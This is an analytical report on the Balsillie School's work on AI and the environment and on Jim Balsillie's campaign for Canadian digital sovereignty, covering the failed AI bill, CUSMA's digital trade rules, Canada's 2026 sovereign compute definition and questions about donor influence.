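Obasesam Okoi's Balsillie Paper, *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* (2025), asked whether AI could deliver its benefits without worsening environmental damage and conflict over resources. Okoi reviewed scholarship, policy documents, news reports and energy data, but did no new fieldwork or measurements. Okoi has no evident tie to the school beyond this paper.

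The strongest evidence concerns energy. Google's electricity use doubled from 12.8 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 25.9 in 2023. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and by one forecast that share would double by 2030. In Spain, farmers objected to a planned Meta data centre that would use about 665 million litres of water a year, and in Alberta the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation opposed a proposed $70 billion data centre complex.

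Some of the paper's other numbers need more care. Okoi included estimates that 10 to 50 answers from GPT-3 use half a litre of water and that a single 100-word email from GPT-4 uses slightly more. The models differ, but Okoi did not explain why the gap is at least tenfold. Okoi also credited MIT researchers with a figure for the carbon emissions from training a model, citing a 2019 magazine article that long predates today's models.

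The argument about conflict is that AI needs chips and servers, these need minerals such as cobalt, and mining has fuelled violence in places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each of these claims is plausible, but electric cars and phones also need cobalt, and the paper's supply-chain data covers everything the large technology companies make. Okoi acknowledged that little research directly links the growth of AI to conflict. The paper gives good reason to investigate the connection but does not measure how much AI contributes to the violence.

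Okoi proposed global rules that would combine enforceable environmental standards for technology companies, compulsory disclosure of energy use and mineral sources, and measures to prevent conflict over mining. The conflict-prevention measures would include using AI to spot illegal mines in satellite images.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly trained a model for 96 percent less than its American rivals. Okoi accepted that the gain in efficiency could be real but worried that companies would use it to avoid questions about mines and power stations. Efficiency still matters to the forecast, because total energy use depends on how far savings per task offset growth in use.

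### Advanced AI and influence on policy

None of these works is mainly about humans losing control of advanced AI. The two papers on agents come closest, but they deal with holding an operator accountable for a security tool, not with a system that resists its operators. Fitz-Gerald and colleagues opened with the debate over whether AI threatens humanity's existence, then turned to disinformation.

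CIGI has a separate programme, the Global AI Risks Initiative, which aims to reduce global risks from advanced AI systems. Its special report *AI National Security Scenarios* explored several ways AI might develop and urged governments to prepare immediately for the most difficult ones, since they might have little time. CIGI's *Sitemap* (2026) also lists its own commentary on subjects such as AI in war and China's open models. The two institutions still share authors. In 2025 CIGI published a protocol for AI in health care by Yazdinejad, Hinton and others, including Maral Niazi, who had supported the school's research cluster on conflict and security as a doctoral student.

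Apart from Haggart and Tusikov's book, the school's work on AI consists mostly of short policy articles, teaching cases and student briefs. The students often write about subjects closer to data policy than to AI. The 2026 collection includes data sovereignty among its themes, according to the school's *BSIA releases "The Age of Unpredictability"*, but the prize for best brief went to one on trade.

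A year earlier, the Balsillie School had given the prize to Carissa Hubbard, Justin Myers and Reagan Roopnarine for a proposal to support data unions as a response to digital authoritarianism. Their mentor, Laurier professor Jeremy Hunsinger, had taken part in the 2021 workshop, where participants also discussed unions for data governance.

There is little evidence that this work has influenced policy. Officials at Global Affairs Canada advised the students who wrote *Unlikely Allies*, and former officials judged the 2026 briefs, but this does not show that the department acted on any recommendation. Citations so far are also weak evidence of influence. *FAIR-A4* cites the earlier paper on cyber defence, but Yazdinejad and Karimipour wrote both.

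## Jim Balsillie's campaign on data and digital sovereignty, and its place in the school

Many of the school's authors want Canada to control more of its own data and technology. Jim Balsillie has campaigned publicly for this since 2015, when he argued in The Globe and Mail that Canadians could innovate but lacked the means to win. His cause is digital sovereignty, a country's ability to set and enforce its own rules over the data, software and computing it depends on.

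### Balsillie's argument

Balsillie set out most of his case in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Jim Balsillie* (2026), an interview for federal officials. He used the jacket he was wearing as an example. Whoever sewed it might have earned $50, while the owner of the design earns money each time a shop sells one. The design is an intangible asset, and its value comes from the legal right to stop others from copying it.

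In slides for a national summit, Balsillie (2025) reported that intangible assets made up 17 percent of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1975 and 91 percent in 2019. These figures measure what investors will pay for American companies, so they do not show how much of Canada's income or employment depends on intangibles.

Balsillie describes a "rentier economy", in which owners of patents, designs and data collect more and more of the money while the people who do the work get less. He thinks Canadian governments still court foreign branch plants as if they brought technology, managers and local suppliers. When a foreign company announces a $5 billion project, he said, $4 billion of it may be the company's own machinery and technology. The profits and data then leave the country, as does much of the intellectual property from research that Canadian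 taxpayers fund.

A 2021 brief that Balsillie wrote for a parliamentary committee, summarized in Appleton's *Code Before Clause* (2025), described Canada as paying rent on intellectual property and data instead of collecting it. In this view, digital rules in trade agreements prolong this arrangement by letting foreign platforms take value out of Canada and reinvest it elsewhere. Balsillie makes a similar point about technical standards. He noted in the interview that when the United States left 66 international organizations, it stayed in three that set standards, which he sees as a plan to build American patents into the world's supply chains. By this reasoning, a country without its own rules, and without officials who understand other countries' rules, loses both income and control.

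Balsillie draws on his career at BlackBerry. By his account, all of the company's profit in its last good years came from services, about $1.1 billion a quarter. He resigned in 2012 after the company dropped his plan to offer its messaging service on rival phones.

The argument explains who profits from a patent or a platform better than it explains Canada's economic troubles. Balsillie blames the loss of factory jobs in Ontario on policies that favoured foreign-owned branch plants, and cites Toyota's plan to bring humanoid robots into its plant there. But a Canadian-owned carmaker could have bought the same robots.

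### His views on AI and the failed AI bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, was the federal government's attempt at a general law on AI. Balsillie told a House of Commons committee on 14 February 2024 that the act needed a "complete restart", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said that the government had drafted it without consulting the public, that it covered harm to individuals but neglected harm to groups, such as election disinformation, and that it would have the industry ministry regulate an industry the ministry was funding and promoting.

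Balsillie wanted Parliament to separate the act from the rest of the bill and start again with public consultation. He wanted the new law to give people a right to contest decisions that AI systems made about them, and a commissioner independent of the minister to enforce it. He suggested to MPs that the commissioner could work within the existing privacy commissioner's office. The bill failed in January 2025, according to the law professor Teresa Scassa's later testimony to MPs, published on openparliament.ca. Many others had criticized the bill, and there is no sign that Balsillie's testimony caused it to fail.

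He also told the committee that talk of existential risk from AI was "industry's gaslighting" and distracted from surveillance, misinformation and unfair markets. He offered no evidence that companies had invented the concern for this purpose, and a law can address both kinds of harm. He called language models unreliable and their benefits speculative. By January 2026 his emphasis had changed. *Canada must make a course correction immediately* (Lowey, 2026) quoted him describing AI as "machine knowledge capital", which both competes with human workers and complements them. Under that description, AI's economic power is assumed and the main question is who owns it.

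### The bodies through which he campaigns

Balsillie works through several organizations, each with a different constituency.

| Body | Purpose | Balsillie's role |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Canadian Innovators | Lobbies for Canadian technology companies | Co-founder and chair |
| Digital Governance Council | Brings executives together on digital policy and standards | Started the body from which it grew |
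| Centre for Digital Rights | Campaigns on privacy and data, and funds litigation | Founder |
| Canadian SHIELD Institute | Promotes economic nationalism through policy research | Gave $10 million |
| CIGI | Studies global governance | Founder and chair |

The Council of Canadian Innovators launched the SHIELD Institute, according to BetaKit's *CCI launches Balsillie-backed innovation policy institute Canadian SHIELD*. Balsillie's donation to it was twice his 2025 gift to the school and Laurier. He told the Canada School of Public Service that his relationship with CIGI is one of "church and state", in which he chairs the organization and its staff run their own programmes. He also wanted a place to pursue issues as he chose, so he founded the Centre for Digital Rights. One of those issues was a Google-affiliated plan to develop a "smart" district in Toronto, which he opposed.

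### The 2025 gift and the legal centre

Balsillie brought his argument into the school most directly in June 2025, when he gave the school and Laurier $5 million for a Digital Governance Initiative. Wilfrid Laurier University (2025) announced the gift and quoted him on the need for expertise in trade agreements that cover AI, data and intellectual property. The money was to pay for a legal advisory centre and professional training, including the proposed graduate degree.

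The Balsillie Legal Advisory Centre is operating, and its main task in 2026 has been the joint review of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), the three countries' trade treaty. The centre offers governments and civil society groups quick analysis, proposes treaty clauses and advises on foreign laws that extend to Canada. In March it sent the US trade representative a submission on critical minerals, the metals and other materials needed for batteries and electronics. Barry Appleton, an international trade lawyer with practices in Canada and the US, was its interim director in April. His fellowship at the school was due to end in August 2026, according to the Balsillie School's *Barry Appleton*.

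The centre's web page also lists research by its members, but the list doesn't reliably show what the gift has produced, because it includes the school's 2023 paper on AI and disinformation, which came out two years before the gift.

Professional training has started too. In an August 2025 post, the Balsillie School (2025) described a week of sessions that were probably part of the first executive programme. Appleton taught digital governance, and Fitz-Gerald taught policy development. The graduate degree was still "subject to approval" when Wilfrid Laurier University announced it, and it is not one of the school's four current degrees.

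### "Code Before Clause" and the limits in CUSMA

Appleton's paper appeared in the Balsillie Papers two months after the gift. The foreign ministry had consulted the public in July 2025 on a possible digital trade agreement with the European Union. Appleton urged the government to suspend the exploratory talks until Canada had its own law on digital sovereignty and enough trained people to apply it.

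He argues that Canada would be in a weak bargaining position. The EU would arrive with detailed laws on privacy, online platforms, competition and AI. Canada had no AI law and no law on online harms, so its negotiators would have little to defend and would probably end up accepting European rules. A treaty would then bind later governments. Canada also has obligations under CUSMA's digital trade chapter, Chapter 19, and Appleton warned of a "double lock-in" under the two agreements.

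He cited three articles of Chapter 19, each of which could constrain the laws he wanted Canada to pass.

| Article | What it restricts | Part of Appleton's plan that it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 19.11 | Barriers to moving data across borders | Canadian control over sensitive data |
| 19.12 | Requirements to keep data in the country | Interim storage rules for critical public systems and regulated sectors |
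| 19.16 | Requirements to disclose source code | Audits of AI systems |

CUSMA allows exceptions to these limits. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Trade, Technology, and Canadian Sovereignty* (2026), Appleton told officials that American negotiators had put exceptions into the treaty and that Canada could use them too. In *The Same Instrument* (2026), Appleton counted five levels of legal exit, including an exception for essential security in Article 32.2. Canada could therefore pass a sovereignty law under CUSMA, but the US could dispute its use of an exception.

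The plan for Canada's own rules runs in stages over two years. The government would first adopt temporary rules on where to store critical data. Parliament would then pass three acts, covering digital sovereignty, accountability for algorithms and infrastructure protection. New agencies would follow, and Canada would make binding digital trade commitments only after that. If the government negotiated sooner, Appleton wanted it to reserve its right to regulate, get the EU to recognize Canadian standards as equivalent, and stay free to revise its laws.

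Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusions. He wrote that Google and Facebook extract more than $30 billion a year from Canada. But his source put all Canadian digital media revenue at $18.1 billion in 2024, and about 80 percent of that, or some $14.5 billion, went to the two companies. The rest of his figure comes from advertising billed in the US, for which he gave no breakdown. The total is also revenue, and Canadian advertisers received advertising in return.

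He also noted that foreign applicants filed 88 percent of Canadian patent applications in 2023, and took this as a sign that foreigners own what Canadians invent. But foreign companies file patents wherever they sell products, so the figure does not show how many Canadian inventions are foreign-owned.

His point about negotiating without a policy is sound, but Parliament had just failed to pass one AI law, and a pause until it passed three new acts could last for years. Canada would meanwhile forgo an agreement that might reduce its dependence on the US. Another Balsillie-funded body, the Canadian Shield Institute, views Europe more favourably. Its *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) praises the EU's ambition and several member states' taxes on digital companies.

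### Objections and replies

Critics of the sovereignty campaign often agree that dependence on American technology is risky, but disagree about how much Canada has to own. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) reports on a webinar where technology and policy experts argued that France and Germany use American cloud services and AI models while controlling their data through local law. The experts also thought the government's $2.3 billion AI strategy was too small to make much difference to Canadian-owned infrastructure.

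An article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, recommended that Canada build the capacity to "leave, switch, audit and endure" instead of trying to build every layer of AI itself. *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026) reports that speakers from Microsoft and Cohere, which both have a commercial interest in the matter, likewise told a conference that Canada should choose which parts of AI it must control.

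This approach could protect hospitals and tax offices from a sudden loss of service at lower cost. It does less about Balsillie's main complaint, that the profits go abroad. A hospital that can change suppliers is safer, but if all the suppliers are American, the income still leaves Canada. The two sides are partly addressing different problems, one security and the other wealth.

Retaliation is a more immediate danger. The Business Council of Canada's *Consulting Canadians on the operation of the CUSMA* warned of a "devastating impact" in connection with the dispute with the US over Canada's 3 percent digital services tax on large platforms. Appleton's own research shows the threat is serious. The US trade representative's 2026 report listed Canada's plan for a sovereign government cloud as a trade barrier, and American officials had drafted penalties against countries with digital services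 taxes.

Appleton replied that conceding on digital rules would weaken Canada's bargaining position, and proposed that it use its critical minerals as leverage. Events give him some support. According to the Canadian Shield Institute's *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026), Canada gave up the tax to help trade talks with the US and later rolled back a levy on streaming services, but the talks still broke down on 21 August 2026. No one can know whether Canada would have fared better by keeping the tax.

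Other critics think the government's approach does too little to keep the benefits in Canada. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) asks whether $2 billion of public spending on computing will pass through to American technology companies, and argues for publicly owned AI. Balsillie's campaign puts more emphasis on ownership by Canadian companies.

### Canada's 2026 strategy and its definition of sovereign computing

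The federal government has adopted part of Balsillie's programme. In September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, warned that Canada would have to "rent" AI from its neighbours if it did not build it at home (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says*). But the government has not followed Appleton in putting law before capacity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, it has set aside a comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic capacity and narrower laws.

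In November 2026 the government defined a sovereign provider of computing for a fund that helps Canadian companies pay for AI computing. Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, set out the conditions. The provider must:

- be incorporated in Canada
- have ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority
- run its computing infrastructure in Canada
- process and store data in Canada

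The fund covers up to 80 percent of eligible costs with such a provider, and up to 50 percent with the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. At the maximum rates, a sovereign provider could charge two and a half times as much as a foreign one before its customer paid more. The subsidy makes Canadian suppliers competitive, but taxpayers bear much of any extra cost.

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the definition works better for ownership and operations than for data. The US CLOUD Act lets American courts order companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad. Whether the act applies depends on a company's links to the US and its control over the records, so it can apply to a Canadian-owned company with American operations. Appleton told officials that the act applies whenever data passes through a server in the US, a broader claim than Geist's. If Geist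 is right, keeping data in Canada with a Canadian company will not always protect it from American court orders.

### How much influence the donor has

The 2025 gift has affected which subjects the school covers, since it paid for a legal centre on the issues Balsillie campaigns about. Some of the same people are also involved in both the school and his campaign. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which he chairs, was one of the hosts for the school's funded internships. Natalie Raffoul, a patent lawyer who praised the gift at its launch, is a member of the centre, according to the Balsillie School's *Balsillie Legal Advisory Centre*. Fitz-Gerald, Appleton and the patent lawyer James Hinton signed the March submission on minerals, which called for digital sovereignty to be part of any agreement.

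None of this shows that Balsillie tells anyone what to write. Donors tend to support people who already share their concerns, and Appleton published his first book on North American trade in 1994. By 2026, a federal minister was also using similar language about renting technology.

"Code Before Clause" raises a disclosure problem. Appleton recommended that the government put the Digital Governance Council in charge of a national sovereignty strategy, with powers set out in law. He described the council as a neutral, not-for-profit body and did not mention that Balsillie had started it, or that Balsillie had just made another gift to the school. There is no evidence that Balsillie asked for the recommendation or would profit from it, but readers needed to know about the connection to judge the recommendation.

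Some of the school's work departs from Balsillie's views. Ana Brandusescu criticized the government for investing in Cohere without conditions, whereas Balsillie usually complains that Ottawa does too little for Canadian technology companies. *Unlikely Allies*, written by students, calls for Canada to work with China on shared rules for AI, while Balsillie compares the world economy to the Olympics, where everyone is after the same gold medal. Outside the school, CIGI runs a programme on the global risks of advanced AI, even though Balsillie, its chair, has dismissed talk of existential risk. None of this challenges his central claims about trade and intellectual property, and no title on the legal centre's list of publications suggests such a challenge.

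The school has some safeguards. Its legal centre states that individual faculty members' analyses are their personal views, and the University of Waterloo's repository marks Appleton's paper as reviewed. The 2012 memorandum keeps CIGI and the school's board out of academic matters in the degree programmes, so it should protect the proposed degree if the universities approve it. It gives less protection to the legal centre, which advises governments. It was also written to restrain CIGI, but Balsillie made the 2025 gift himself. Laurier did not explain in its announcements who chooses the centre's director or research topics.
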